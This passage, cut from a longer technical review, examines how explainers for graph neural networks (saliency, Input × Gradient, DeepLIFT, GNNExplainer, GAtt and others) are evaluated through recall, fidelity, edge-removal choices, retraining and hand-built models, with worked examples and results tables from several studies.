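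Informative features probably explain part of the reversal between GNNExplainer and saliency. In the early motif tasks, the labels depended on edges and most nodes had no useful features. In the later molecule tasks, atom types carried much of the signal. GNNExplainer still did worse when Proszewska and colleagues scored edges instead of atoms, with an AUROC of 0.52 compared with 0.61 for saliency and 0.56 for Input × Gradient, so its use of edges doesn't fully explain the reversal.

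Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues noticed that explanations became less accurate late in training, even when the networks were not overfitting. Two studies could therefore get different results for the same explainer just because they stopped training at different points.

### Results by signal shape

The table below shows which combinations of explainer and signal shape have direct evidence. "Mass" is short for attribution mass.

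| Signal shape | Saliency | Input × Gradient | DeepLIFT | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | Direct: ranked first in 20 of 20 graphs | Direct: single atoms among its easiest tasks | None | Direct: ranked first in 18 of 20 graphs |
| Hub | Direct: mass 0.77 | None | None | Direct: mass 0.68 |
| Path or module | Direct: mass 0.46 to 0.50; AUROC 0.67 to 0.91 for motif edges | Direct: chemical groups, less accurate than CAM | None | Direct: mass 0.48 to 0.50; AUROC 0.88 to 0.95 for motif edges |
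| Count | Direct: ring counting among its hardest tasks | Direct: ring counting among its hardest tasks | None | Direct: ring counting among its hardest tasks |
| Absence | Direct: 52% of null explanations passed | Direct: 54% passed | None | Direct: 69% passed |

The evidence on paths covers only signals visible in the features of every node along the path. It does not cover Infection, where the nodes between the source and the target are healthy. Faber and colleagues used Infection, but according to the list of explainers in *GraphFramEx*, they tested neither Input × Gradient nor DeepLIFT.

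The comparisons include no results for DeepLIFT. Results for Input × Gradient apply to DeepLIFT only if the two methods give identical scores, and the biases in the GNN that Higgins and colleagues used generally prevent this. Only a direct test can show how many reasoning nodes DeepLIFT finds in networks with such biases.

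## When the labelled nodes are not the nodes the model used

A low recall score may mean that the explainer missed the nodes the model used, or that it found them but they weren't labelled as reasoning nodes. Recall@k can't distinguish between these cases. Faber and colleagues raised this objection in 2021, and it applies to every test that compares an explainer's output with known nodes.

### How a model can depart from the rule

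*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises the cases in which Faber and colleagues consider the comparison unfair. One is a network with a default class, such as the earlier one that detects only houses on BA-2Motifs and otherwise predicts "cycle". Suppose its logit for "cycle" is always 0.5, and its logit for "house" is 1 if it detects a house and 0 otherwise. It classifies every graph correctly, but no node affects the logit for "cycle", so saliency scores every node 0 when it explains that class. In a graph of 25 nodes, the expected Recall@5 is then 0.2, the chance level. If the explainer finds the whole house in the half of the graphs that contain one, its average recall is 0.6, even though it made no mistakes. Reporting recall separately for each class would expose the problem.

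Evidence can also be redundant within a single motif. If a network recognises houses by the triangle of the roof, a faithful explainer ranks the triangle's three nodes first. Its Recall@5 is then 0.6, unless either of the house's two bottom nodes happens to rank fourth or fifth.

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber and colleagues looked for this mismatch in a three-layer GCN trained on BA-Shapes. They fed the network different parts of the graph around a target node and measured the entropy of its prediction, which is low when the network is confident. For the bottom nodes of houses, the house alone gave a lower average entropy than everything within the network's reach (0.95 vs. 1.16). For the middle nodes, the house alone gave a slightly higher average entropy (0.96 vs. 0.93). The triangle or the square alone gave about as low an entropy as the full house.

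One proposal is to choose the ground truth by a search. For each target node, the researcher tries several candidate motifs and keeps the one that gives the right prediction with the lowest entropy. The resulting list of nodes is specific to one network, so two networks trained on the same task could have different lists. But the search is itself a simple explainer. It finds a part of the graph that is enough for the prediction, which may differ from the part the network used on the full graph.

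Recall can also be undeservedly high, because some tasks have trivially correct explanations. In the Saturation task, a node's label depends on its red and blue neighbours. If a node has ten neighbours, four of them coloured, an explainer that ranks those ten first, in any order, has a Recall@10 of 1, whatever the network has learned. Only the node and its neighbours can affect a one-layer network's prediction for that node, so the chance level is 10/11, or 0.91, rather than the 0.005 obtained by counting every node in a graph of 2,000. Agarwal and colleagues warn that on some existing benchmarks even a random node or edge can recover the ground truth.

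An explainer has little to find in a network that has not learned the task. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) built a task in which every graph contains two houses and the label depends on whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold. The average test accuracy of a GIN rose from 0.62 with two layers to 1.00 with five. The usual precaution of explaining only correct predictions would not be enough for the two-layer network. If the two classes are equally common and the network outputs a random class for every graph it has not learned to classify, it has learned to classify 24% of the graphs and gets another 38% right by chance, which is most of its correct predictions.

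Other networks have to use irrelevant nodes because of their architecture. Suppose a network detects marked nodes, and its readout takes the mean of the marks. With two marked nodes out of ten, the mean is 0.2. Deleting an unmarked node raises it to 0.22, so unmarked nodes affect the readout, and an explainer is right to give them some credit.

Architecture can also keep a network from using a reasoning node that is too far away, and even nodes within reach may have little influence. *Reachability Is Not Enough* (Bianchi, 2026) measures influence by the size of each node's gradient and adds it up by distance. In networks that repeatedly average over neighbours, influence typically spreads like a random walk, so doubling its range takes about four times as many rounds of message passing. Trained models with similar reach differed widely in how they used distant nodes, and a low average error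 sometimes masked failures on those nodes. A four-layer network for Infection may therefore not use an infected node three steps away, even though the node is within reach.

Faber and colleagues designed Infection, Community and Saturation to avoid these problems, and Agarwal and colleagues did the same with ShapeGGen. Careful design makes a network less likely to depart from the rule, but it can't show what a particular trained network learned.

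### Models built by hand

If researchers set a network's weights by hand instead of training it, they know how it reaches its answers. Monti et al. (2024) built three types of node classifier this way in *A True-to-the-Model Axiomatic Benchmark for Graph-Based Explainers*. Their principle is that an explainer should detect whether a model relies on a given feature. For each classifier, they proved that the features that can change the prediction are exactly those they had designated as important. They then ran explainers on synthetic and real graphs and found that easily overlooked technical details often affected the results in counterintuitive ways.

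Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025), in *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, extended the idea to edges. Their network imitates label propagation, a method in which each unlabelled node repeatedly adopts the majority label of its neighbours. With one layer and two labels, red and blue, the network computes

P(red) = σ(r − b)

where r and b are the numbers of red and blue neighbours, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference into a probability. With three red neighbours and one blue, the probability of red is σ(2) = 0.88.

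Removing one red neighbour's edge lowers the probability of the predicted class to σ(1) = 0.73, so the prediction stays the same. A test that removes edges one at a time would therefore find none important. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson look for minimal sets of edges whose removal lowers this probability to 0.5 or less, and count an edge as important if it belongs to any such set. Here, each pair of red edges is a minimal set, so all three red edges are important and the blue one is not. Applied to nodes, the same definition selects both marked nodes in Model A, where neither matters alone.

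They tested GNNExplainer, integrated gradients, LRP and a variant of backpropagation called deconvolution on two-layer versions of the network. They scored each explainer by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is stricter than AUROC when few edges are relevant. On two sparse citation networks, Cora and PubMed, GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and LRP all reached about 0.99. On the larger and denser OGBN-ArXiv, LRP reached 0.98, GNNExplainer 0.95 and integrated gradients 0.92.

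In many errors, an explainer correctly gave a low score to the edge from a neighbour to the target but gave high scores to edges leading into that neighbour. If the last edge on a route is unimportant, the earlier edges on that route should be too. Lowering the earlier edges' scores accordingly raised integrated gradients from 0.92 to 0.97 on OGBN-ArXiv. GNNExplainer barely improved, because it tended to give high scores to the whole misleading route.

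This test did not include saliency, Input × Gradient or DeepLIFT, but the one-layer example suggests that saliency would score the unimportant blue edge as highly as the red ones, because it ignores signs.

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, did test saliency and Input × Gradient. They built 14 networks, each of which detects one chemical motif in real molecules, and found no classification errors on millions of molecules. Each network came with two readouts. If p_v is a number that is positive only when the network has found the motif at atom v, the readouts are

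r_1 = the largest p_v in the molecule

r_2 = ReLU(1 − Π_v ReLU(1 − p_v))

where Π_v means the product over all atoms. Both readouts give the same yes-or-no answers, but the explanations differed greatly. Saliency and Input × Gradient did well with r_1 and collapsed with r_2.

The second readout contains the same step as Model A. Once p_v reaches 1, the input to the inner ReLU is zero or less, so its slope is 0 and the gradient is zero for every atom. Integrated gradients avoids this, and with r_2 it ranked every motif atom above every other atom in all test molecules for 11 of the 14 motifs. With r_1, it did so for only one motif.

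GNNExplainer was perfect on one motif with r_2 but no better than random on most of the others, whereas it scored 0.95 or more on label propagation. Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson had run it for 10,000 rounds because its results improved with more rounds, while Matuszek and colleagues used the default settings. The networks also differ, so the number of rounds may explain only part of the gap.

DeepLIFT was not tested here either. Its Rescale rule can handle the zero slope in r_2, but these networks also multiply terms for the sender, the receiver and the bond, so DeepLIFT's scores would depend on how the software treats multiplication.

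Even for a network built by hand, someone has to decide which nodes count as important. If a molecule contains the motif twice, r_1 passes the gradient to only one copy, but the ground truth lists both. Matuszek and colleagues count this as a failure. But one could argue that saliency is faithful here, because a small change to the other copy would not affect the output.

They also warn against using their results to rank explainers. A hand-built network can show that an explainer fails and why, but not how often the same failure occurs in trained networks.

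### Removing the highlighted parts

For a trained network, researchers usually test faithfulness with fidelity. If c is the predicted class and G the full graph, its two versions are

Fid+ = P(c | G) − P(c | G without the highlighted part)

Fid− = P(c | G) − P(c | highlighted part alone)

A high Fid+ means that the explanation is comprehensive, and a Fid− close to 0 means that it is sufficient.

Explanations can score well on recall but poorly on fidelity. Himmelhuber and colleagues kept only the six edges that GNNExplainer had scored highest for each node in BA-Shapes. Average recall was 0.65 for the top nodes of houses, higher than for the middle nodes (0.51) or the bottom nodes (0.57). But when the network received only those six edges, its prediction changed for 66% of the top nodes, compared with 19% overall. If the overall figure weights every house node equally, the prediction changed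 for only about 7% of the middle and bottom nodes.

Redundant evidence is a problem for fidelity too. As with Model A, when either of two motifs is enough for the prediction, an explanation that includes only one of them has a Fid+ of 0.

More generally, both fidelity and occlusion remove parts of the graph, which can produce inputs unlike the training data. In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) extracted the explanatory fragments from toxic molecules and found that a trained network represented these fragments more like non-toxic molecules. The fragments were valid evidence of toxicity, but the network had never seen them on their own.

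They also scored artificial explanations with a sufficiency measure that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the highlighted part fully preserves the original prediction. The true edges scored only about 0.5 on all but one of the datasets with a known ground truth. On BA-2Motifs, random edges scored highest. On a dataset of handwritten digits converted to graphs, an explanation that ranked the true edges last scored highest. A measure that scores random edges above the true ones can't reliably evaluate explainers on the same network.

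Some results are better. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports that removal-based scores and ground-truth scores ranked explainers similarly on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a set of mutagenic molecules. This agreement supports fidelity only on tasks where the networks rely on the labelled parts.

Replacing what lies outside the explanation, instead of deleting it, can keep inputs more familiar. *BAGEL* uses a version of fidelity that averages the prediction over different values of the features outside the explanation. This leaves the edges in place, but random combinations of features may also be unrealistic.

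Fidelity can also miss explanations that are unrelated to the prediction. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) describes such explanations from networks that explain their own predictions, and reports that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect them.

### What it means to remove an edge

Removing an edge can mean two things in a GNN. Di Mauro and colleagues distinguish structural deletion, which takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, from message suppression, which keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

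Suppose a node averages the values of three neighbours, 6, 0 and 0, and gets 2. Deleting the edge from one of the neighbours with value 0 raises the mean to 3, because the node now averages only two values. Suppressing that neighbour's message instead leaves the mean at 2, because the node still divides by three. So whether the edge matters depends on how it is removed. If the node summed the values, the result would be 6 either way.

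Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two kinds of removal always give the same result if adding a zero message never changes the aggregate and no edge affects the weights of the others. A GIN that sums its neighbours' messages meets both conditions. A GCN does not, because deleting an edge changes the node degrees it uses to scale messages. Neither does a GAT, because deleting an edge redistributes attention among the remaining edges.

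To measure how much this matters, they ranked edges with two versions of integrated gradients, each based on one kind of removal, and tested both rankings under both kinds. On GINs, the two tests agreed up to rounding error. On GCNs and a newer version of the GAT, each ranking had higher fidelity than the other under the kind of removal it was based on in nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and architecture with usable results. A comparison can therefore favour an explainer just because the explainer and the test remove edges in the same way.

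The GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric suppresses messages. Di Mauro and colleagues kept its rankings fixed and tested them with both message suppression and structural deletion. Fidelity differed clearly between the two in 7 of the 11 combinations. For GCNs on BA-2Motifs, suppression gave higher fidelity when they measured the change in the logit, but structural deletion did when they measured the change in the probability. They don't consider either kind of removal correct in general. They recommend that studies state which kind they used, which output they measured and whether they removed both directions of an edge together. They also recommend trying both kinds when the research question doesn't determine which to use.

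### A benchmark without node labels

*Measuring What Matters*, the benchmark that Nerini and colleagues published in July 2026, covers eight explainers, including saliency, Input × Gradient and GNNExplainer but not DeepLIFT. It uses no reasoning nodes. The researchers trained two-layer GCNs and GATs on five datasets, each with a node task and an edge task, and produced about two million explanations.

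Their main measure of faithfulness, pertinence, works as follows:

1. Rank the features or edges by their attribution scores.
2. Change them one at a time, starting with the highest score, until the prediction changes or the number of changes reaches 100. Changing an edge means deleting it, and changing a feature means replacing it with the value from a typical example with a different prediction.
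3. Make the same number of changes in random order.
4. Count the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than the random order.

For example, the output might fall from 1.0 to 0.7 and then to 0.4 with the explainer's order, and from 1.0 to 0.9 and then to 0.4 with a random one. Pertinence is then 0.5, because the explainer's order gives the lower output at the first step, but the tie at the second counts as a failure. The final score is an average over many random orders.

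| Task | Saliency, features | Input × Gradient, features | GNNExplainer, features | Saliency, edges | Input × Gradient, edges | GNNExplainer, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Node regression | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Edge classification | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Edge regression | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

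Input × Gradient was the best of the three in every task, for both features and edges. In node classification, changing the prediction took an average of 25 feature changes with its ranking and 50 with saliency's. GNNExplainer was better than saliency at ranking features, but its edge rankings were close to random.

For edges, saliency and Input × Gradient probably differ because saliency ignores the gradient's sign. Explainers usually give every edge a weight of 1, so Input × Gradient equals the plain gradient, and saliency is its absolute value. Saliency therefore gives high ranks to edges that count against the prediction, and deleting those edges strengthens the prediction.

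For features, the test also suits Input × Gradient better than saliency, because pertinence measures whether an explainer finds what contributed to the output, while saliency measures sensitivity. In the Cora dataset, the features record which words occur in a paper. Saliency can rank an absent word first if adding it would change the prediction a lot. But the typical paper from another class usually lacks that word too, so replacing the feature with that paper's value changes nothing, and the resulting tie counts as a failure.

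Proszewska and colleagues found the opposite order when they scored explainers against labelled atoms. The two studies used different networks and data, so this doesn't prove that the labels caused the reversal. But someone who wants to know what a model used could easily choose wrongly between saliency and Input × Gradient by relying on recall alone.

### Retraining on what remains

Retraining addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Amara and colleagues remove the highest-scored edges from every training and test graph, then continue training the network on the reduced graphs. They repeat this for 10% to 90% of the edges, in steps of 10%. Because the network has now seen graphs with missing edges, a fall in test accuracy should mean that the removed edges carried useful information.

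They checked the procedure on graphs that contain either a house or a grid, using three artificial explainers. When they removed the true edges first, accuracy fell sharply after the first 10%. When they removed edges at random, it began to fall after 20%. When they removed the true edges last, accuracy did not fall, although it had fallen without retraining. This confirms that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the ordinary removal test.

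On five of the six datasets, gradient methods (saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, a relative of CAM) and occlusion removed the smallest amount of useful information, in several cases less than a random choice of edges did. GNNExplainer removed more, about as much as removing the true edges did. This reverses the ranking of edges in *Measuring What Matters*.

However, the test did a poor job of separating good explanations from bad ones on most of these datasets. On all but one of those with a known ground truth, removing random edges hurt accuracy about as much as removing the true ones. One reason is that losing a few edges of a motif can be as harmful as losing all of them. GNNExplainer's edges could therefore score as well as the true edges in this test without being the right ones.

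Retraining also changes what the test measures, from whether the original network used the removed edges to how much those edges help predict the label, given the rest of the graph. Suppose every toxic molecule in a dataset contains two chemical groups that each indicate toxicity, and the original network uses only one of them. If an explainer correctly identifies that group and the researcher removes it from every molecule, the retrained network can learn to use the other. Accuracy then stays the same, and the explanation looks uninformative even though it was correct.

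*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* keeps the graphs whole and trains a new network to rely on the highlighted nodes. During training, a penalty pushes the gradients of all other nodes towards zero. The new network then makes predictions on data that differ systematically from its training data. For instance, it may train on the lightest quarter of the molecules and face the heavier ones in the test. The Explanation-Generalization Score of an explainer is

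EGS = (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy × 100%

where "ordinary" means a network trained without the penalty, and both accuracies come from the unfamiliar data. If guidance raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77, the EGS is 10%.

The reasoning is that the true causes of a label remain valid when other things change, so a network that relies on them should generalise better. The researchers first confirmed that guiding a network with the ground-truth nodes improved generalisation. They then applied the score to eight explainers on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, training 11,200 models in total.

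EGS is more like recall than fidelity, although it doesn't need a list of nodes to score an explainer. If the original network relied on a shortcut that works only for light molecules, a faithful explanation would highlight the shortcut, and guidance based on that explanation would generalise badly. A low EGS, like low recall, can therefore result from a flaw in the model rather than in the explainer.

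The penalty may also fail because an output can depend on nodes whose gradients are zero, as Model A shows. A guided network could therefore keep the penalty low by saturating, while still using the nodes it is supposed to ignore.

### Explaining an untrained model

A much easier check is to run the explainer on a network with the same architecture and random weights. This network has learned nothing about the task, so any recall above chance must come from the graph, the features or the explainer.

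Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image classifiers in 2018, along with a second one in which the network trains on random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports that only two of the methods they tested fully passed. Most of the others produced images that looked much the same whether or not the network had learned anything.

The simplified Infection network shows how this can happen on graphs. It was never trained, yet Input × Gradient found more reasoning nodes than chance would, and edge gradients found all of them. A study that reported the same scores for a trained network could not attribute them to training.

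The most useful figure is therefore the difference in recall between the trained and untrained networks. If recall is 0.80 with the trained network and averages 0.75 over several sets of random weights, training accounts for only 0.05. The explainers that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested on molecules passed this check on average.

Failing this check doesn't prove that an explainer always ignores a network's weights. An architecture can make the right inputs more influential before any training, as message passing does when the reasoning nodes are close to the target. The result applies to one combination of explainer, architecture and task, and another task could show a difference between the trained and untrained networks.

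### Reading recall and faithfulness together

Recall is most informative when the same explanations are also tested for faithfulness. In the table below, "high" recall means clearly above both chance and the score for an untrained network. "High" faithfulness means clearly better than random explanations of the same size, preferably on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give different results when evidence is redundant, as in Model A.

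| Recall | Faithfulness | Most likely meaning | Alternative to rule out | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model uses the reasoning nodes, and the explainer found them. | The explanation is so large that it includes almost everything. | Compare smaller explanations. |
| High | Low | The explanation fits the rule but not the model, for example because the explainer favours nearby nodes. | The test gave the model unfamiliar inputs, or spare evidence preserved the prediction. | Repeat the test with another kind of removal, and remove all copies of the evidence together. |
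| Low | High | The model uses other nodes, such as part of a motif or a shortcut. | The model uses the listed nodes, but the explainer returned only one of several sufficient sets. | Accept any sufficient set as correct, and test the model on graphs without the suspected shortcut. |
| Low | Low | The explainer failed, for example because of saturation. | The model answers by default or has not learned the task, so there is little to find. | Check accuracy and recall for each class, then try the explainer on a hand-built model. |

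## How the choice of explainer changes which models look interpretable

Recall, the share of the reasoning nodes that an explanation contains, comes from running one explainer on one model, so it describes the pair. Another explainer can close the gap in recall between two models or reverse it. Researchers sometimes overlook this when they see that Model B's explanations contain more of the reasoning nodes than Model A's and conclude that Model B is more interpretable.

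### Two models that use the same nodes

Recall that Model A computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the marks on six nodes. Let Model B output s itself, and count any output of at least 0.5 as a yes. The two models then give the same answer on every graph whose marks are all 0 or 1. When nodes 1 and 2 have marks, both models get their answer from those two marks and from nothing else. Yet the expected Recall@2 depends on the explainer:

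| Explainer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Input × Gradient | 1/3 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, reference of zeros | 1 | 1 |
| GNNExplainer, with entropy penalty | 0.6 | 1 |

Saliency gives all six nodes the same score within each model, because every gradient is 0 in Model A and 1 in Model B. Input × Gradient multiplies those gradients by the marks, which separates the marked nodes from the others only in Model B. DeepLIFT finds both marked nodes in both models.

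The GNNExplainer row assumes that the unmarked nodes end with a weight of 0. In Model A, one marked node is enough, so the penalties remove the other. For Model B, the row assumes that the logit of "yes" is s − 0.5. Each marked node then raises the probability enough to outweigh its size penalty, so GNNExplainer keeps both.

Input × Gradient has a recall of 1 on Model B and 1/3 on Model A, so someone who ran only this explainer could conclude that Model B relies more on the right nodes. The gap reflects a real difference, since Model A stops responding to further marks once it has one. It shows that Input × Gradient works better on Model B, which is useful to know if no other explainer is available.

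Model B doesn't have the higher recall under every setting either. With a DeepLIFT reference of all ones, Model A's expected recall falls to 1/3, and Model B's recall is 0. In Model B, the marked nodes equal the reference and score 0, while each unmarked node scores −1, so ranking by absolute value puts the four unmarked nodes first.

### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

Longa and colleagues ran the largest test of how architectures and explainers interact, combining eight architectures with 12 explainers on six synthetic tasks. They aimed for a training accuracy of at least 95%, and dropped GAT and GraphSAGE (which averages over neighbours) from three of the four graph-level tasks because they didn't reach it.

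These are some of their AUROC values for Grid, where the network has to detect a three-by-three grid:

| Explainer | GCN | GIN | Set2Set | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.735 | 0.327 | 0.449 | 0.667 |
| Integrated gradients, nodes | 0.364 | 0.108 | 0.176 | 0.097 |
| SubgraphX | 0.648 | 0.698 | 0.823 | 0.858 |
| RG-Explainer | 0.983 | 0.972 | 0.089 | 0.998 |

RG-Explainer builds subgraphs by reinforcement learning. GraphConv applies separate weights to a node's own vector and to the sum of its neighbours' vectors. Set2Set has the same layers as the GCN but uses a recurrent network as its readout.

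Of these four architectures, the GCN ranks first under GNNExplainer and last under SubgraphX. In the full Grid results, four of the six architectures rank first under at least one explainer. PGM-Explainer scored between 0.484 and 0.487 on all six, so it could not have distinguished between them, whatever they had learned.

Replacing only the GCN's readout with the recurrent one lowers AUROC from 0.983 to 0.089 under RG-Explainer but raises it from 0.648 to 0.823 under SubgraphX. The two networks had similar test accuracy (0.998 and 0.97).

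A very low value can also come from an inverted ranking, as with GraphConv's 0.097 under integrated gradients. Reversing that ranking would give 0.903, so the method does separate the grid's nodes from the rest.

Explainers with similar scores can also give different explanations. On Stars, where the task is to count star-shaped motifs, Longa and colleagues explained the same GIN with class activation mapping and integrated gradients. For graphs with two stars, the AUROC values were 0.81 and 0.84, and fidelity was nearly identical. But class activation mapping always gave the highest score to the centre of a star, while integrated gradients favoured the outer nodes.

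Across all graph-level tasks, the GCN was on average the easiest architecture to explain and the GIN the hardest. Longa and colleagues suggest that this may be because most explainers were developed and tested on GCNs. In node classification, the GIN did best on fidelity and GraphSAGE did best on agreement with the reasoning nodes, so how hard the GIN is to explain also depends on the task and the measure.

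### Two readings of the same attention weights

Using a GAT's own attention weights as an explanation still requires a choice of method, because each layer has a separate set of weights and these have to be combined into one score per edge. Earlier comparisons, including the one that introduced GNNExplainer, averaged the weights over the layers. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) propose GAtt, which follows the routes by which information reaches the target.

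Write A(m) for the matrix of attention weights in layer m. For a network with L layers, the GAtt score of the edge from node i to node j, when explaining node v, is

Σ_m [A(L) · A(L−1) · … · A(m+1)]_{v,j} · [A(m)]_{j,i}

The formula sums over all layers. For each layer, it multiplies the edge's attention weight by the weights on every later step to v. The last layer has no later steps, so only edges that lead directly into v count there.

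Shin and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer GAT trained on Infection. The edge from node 40 to the target, node 27, has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. Information that crosses the edge in the first layer then has to stay at node 27 through the second, a step that also has a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, while its average weight over the two layers is 0.575.

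Suppose a more distant edge, from node 70 to node 40, has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average is 0.9, so averaging ranks it above the edge from node 40 to node 27. But information that crosses the distant edge in the second layer reaches node 40 too late to affect node 27. Information that crosses it in the first layer must still pass from node 40 to node 27, at a weight of 0.25. GAtt therefore gives the distant edge only 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and ranks it below the edge from node 40 to node 27.

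In one example from Shin and colleagues, GAtt highlights the correct infection path, while averaging the same network's attention weights over layers does not. They conclude that attention-based GNNs are "indeed highly explainable" with the right calculation. That is a strong conclusion, since the formula uses only the attention weights. A neighbour whose vector is all zeros contributes a zero message even if its attention weight is 0.9. Still, a GAT may have looked uninterpretable in an earlier study because its attention weights were averaged over layers.

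### Picking the best explainer for each model

If different explainers suit different models, one option is to choose the best explainer for each model. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, do this as the first step of AIM, a framework of ten measures for comparing models. They use AIM to develop XGKN, a graph kernel network. Graph kernel networks compare each node's neighbourhood with a few small learned graphs, called filters, and predict the label from the similarities.

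XGKN comes with its own explainer, SHAPExplainer. It first uses Shapley values to compute how much each filter contributed to the output, averaging the filter's effect over all the orders in which the filters could be added. It then divides each filter's contribution among the nodes in proportion to their similarity to the filter. If a filter contributes 3 and one node has a third of the total similarity, that node gets 1 from this filter.

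The table shows the Jaccard similarity between the highlighted nodes and the motif on BA-2Motifs. KerGNN and GKNN are earlier graph kernel networks, and ProtGNN compares parts of a graph with learned prototypes. A dash means the study has no result for that pair.

| Model | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | Shapley value sampling | SHAPExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | – |
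| GAT | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | – |
| ProtGNN | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| GKNN | – | – | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| KerGNN | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| XGKN | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

XGKN scores lowest under each of the three general-purpose explainers. Under its own explainer, it scores 0.50, the same as the GIN under integrated gradients. When each model is scored with its best explainer, XGKN ties for first.

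A kernel network computes similarities between neighbourhoods and filters. SHAPExplainer uses those similarities directly, which is a good argument for a dedicated explainer. But it attributes each neighbourhood's similarity to the central node, even though other nodes contribute to it. XGKN reduces this problem by counting only walks that start at the central node.

The study doesn't give a chance level, but we can calculate one. Each BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes, five of them in the motif, so highlighting every node would give a Jaccard similarity of 5/25 = 0.20. The GAT under GNNExplainer and the GKNN under Shapley value sampling score exactly 0.20, so these explanations may contain no information about the motif. XGKN's three lowest scores are below 0.20.

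Proszewska and Siddharth chose the explainers by their agreement with the labelled nodes, then reported that same agreement as a result. They chose the cut-off for highlighting a node the same way, from nine values. Picking the highest of several noisy scores gives a result that is too high on average. If the explainers are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of four exceeds the true value by about one standard error, and the better of two by about 0.56 standard errors. The standard deviations here are around 0.1 over ten runs, so the standard error is about 0.03 and this bias is small compared with XGKN's gain from 0.16 to 0.50. It could matter for closer comparisons, especially when one model has more candidate explainers than another.

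The choice of cut-off had a larger effect on some scores. Raising XGKN's cut-off by one step lowered its similarity from 0.50 to 0.38, and moving KerGNN's by one step in either direction lowered it from 0.33 to about 0.26. Proszewska and Siddharth found no statistically significant differences, but large variation between runs made changes of this size hard to detect.

On MUTAG, the choice of explainer mattered much less for XGKN, with scores between 0.70 and 0.80. A more accurate model can look less interpretable. ProtGNN, the most accurate model on this dataset, classified 89% of molecules correctly, but its agreement with the labelled atoms was 0.65 under the explainer the study chose for it. GKNN, the least accurate, classified 76% correctly and had an agreement of 0.80.

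### Built-in scores compared with explainers

Some models need no separate explainer because the prediction is a sum of node scores. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues introduced one called AMIGA in 2026. It predicts

s(G) = β_0 + Σ_v z_v

z_v = F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v) · B(c_v)

where x_v holds the features of node v and c_v records how many copies of each motif contain v. F gives the effect of the features, S gives the effect of the motifs, and the product covers cases in which a feature matters only inside a certain motif. The motifs are shapes of three to five nodes that occur more often in the training graphs than in randomly rewired versions.

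They compared AMIGA's built-in scores with scores from two earlier additive models, GNAN and G-NAMRFF, and from two explainers applied to a GIN. The target in BA-Reg 1 is the sum of the features inside a planted house, and the target in BA-Reg 2 is the number of houses. The error columns show the mean absolute error of the predictions.

| Model and source of scores | AUROC, BA-Reg 1 | Error, BA-Reg 1 | AUROC, BA-Reg 2 | Error, BA-Reg 2 |
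|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, GNNExplainer | 0.94 | 108.4 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| GIN, integrated gradients | 0.88 | 108.4 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GNAN, built-in | 0.71 | 372.1 | 0.45 | 8.87 |
| G-NAMRFF, built-in | 0.50 | 441.2 | 0.54 | 4.91 |
| AMIGA, built-in | 0.99 | 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

On BA-Reg 2, the GIN looks more interpretable than GNAN under GNNExplainer (0.72 vs. 0.45) and less interpretable under integrated gradients (0.22 vs. 0.45). Both gaps are more than two standard errors over the five seeds, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. AMIGA ranks first in either case.

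The models did not solve the tasks equally well, however. On BA-Reg 1, the GIN's error was 26 times AMIGA's. On BA-Reg 2, G-NAMRFF and a graph transformer had the same error of 4.91, with no variation between seeds, so both probably predicted about the same number for every graph. If G-NAMRFF never learned to count houses, there is no reason to expect its scores to identify them, and an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't measure how interpretable a successful version would be.

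AMIGA's perfect score on BA-Reg 2 is also partly due to the match between the model and the task. Its candidate motifs include every connected shape of up to five nodes, including the house, so the network receives the number of houses around each node and has little left to learn. When Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues removed the motif effects and kept only the features, the error rose from about 0.01 to 5.15. The result is good evidence that AMIGA's scores work when its motif list fits the task, but weaker evidence for tasks with larger or unfamiliar patterns.

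Even built-in scores involve choices. GNAN's usual score for a node includes contributions from other nodes, weighted by distance. In an example from the AMIGA paper, node u contributes 1 to the sum and node v contributes 0. With a weight of 0.5 between them, GNAN gives v a score of 0.5. Reporting each node's own feature contribution instead might change GNAN's AUROC without changing the model.

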